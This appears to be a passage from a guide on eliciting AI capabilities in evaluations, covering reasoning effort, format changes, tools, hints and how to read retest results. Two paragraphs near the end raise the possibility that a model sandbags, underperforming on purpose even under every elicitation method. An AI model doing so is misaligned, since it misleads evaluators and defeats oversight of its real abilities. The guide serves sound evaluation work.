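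More reasoning can raise scores a lot, but the gain depends on the model and the kind of item. With reasoning off, Gemini 3.6 Flash had an all-16 score of 8.0%. High effort raised it to 44.7%, and low effort achieved 78% of that gain. For Gemini 4 Neon, scores at low and very high effort differed by only about one percentage point. Extra reasoning does little for vision questions, so a model that still fails them may need a different format.

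A change of format can separate trouble reading an item from trouble solving it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that weaker models more often misread the material or broke the instructions, while the best models more often failed at the task itself. If a model can't say what is in a puzzle's picture, its wrong answer is poor evidence about its reasoning, so an evaluator can describe the picture in words and see whether the model then solves the puzzle.

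Tools and prompts don't always help. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment that measured the effect of each part of an agent's software separately. Tools raised the success rate by 3.3 percentage points and long-term memory raised it by 5.6, but a new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. A failed retest may therefore mean that the new conditions were worse. These figures are averages over many tasks, and the effects on the flagged items could be much larger or smaller.

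Hints need more caution than the other changes because they supply part of the solution. *STaD* (2026) gave models some of the intermediate results in mathematics and reasoning problems, and success rates rose on all three benchmarks. The rise shows which step the model could not complete alone, and *STaD* states that it is not an improvement in capability.

### Reading the result

If the gap closes, the model can solve the flagged items under the new conditions, and the original score understated what it can do. A gain from a higher length limit suggests that the original answers were cut off. A gain from a calculator suggests that arithmetic was the obstacle, though the model still can't do that arithmetic unaided.

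A new prompt might close the gap by removing a reason for sandbagging, or just by explaining the task better. The scores would look the same either way, so they don't show whether the model had held back on purpose. The model also may not have reached its limit, because better tools or further training might raise its scores again. For this reason, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gave models larger budgets and let them resubmit answers, treats its results as a conservative lower bound.

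If the gap persists, it is more likely that the model lacks the skill, especially if the evaluator tried several strong elicitation methods and the controls improved. But all of those methods may have missed what the model needed, and a deliberately underperforming model could have kept doing so under every condition.

Repeated failures can also happen by chance. A model with a 5% chance of solving an item on each independent attempt would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time. Given 100 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once. For a persistent gap, evaluators should therefore report the conditions and the number of attempts, as in "no successes in 20 attempts with a code interpreter and high reasoning effort", rather than conclude that the model can't do the task.
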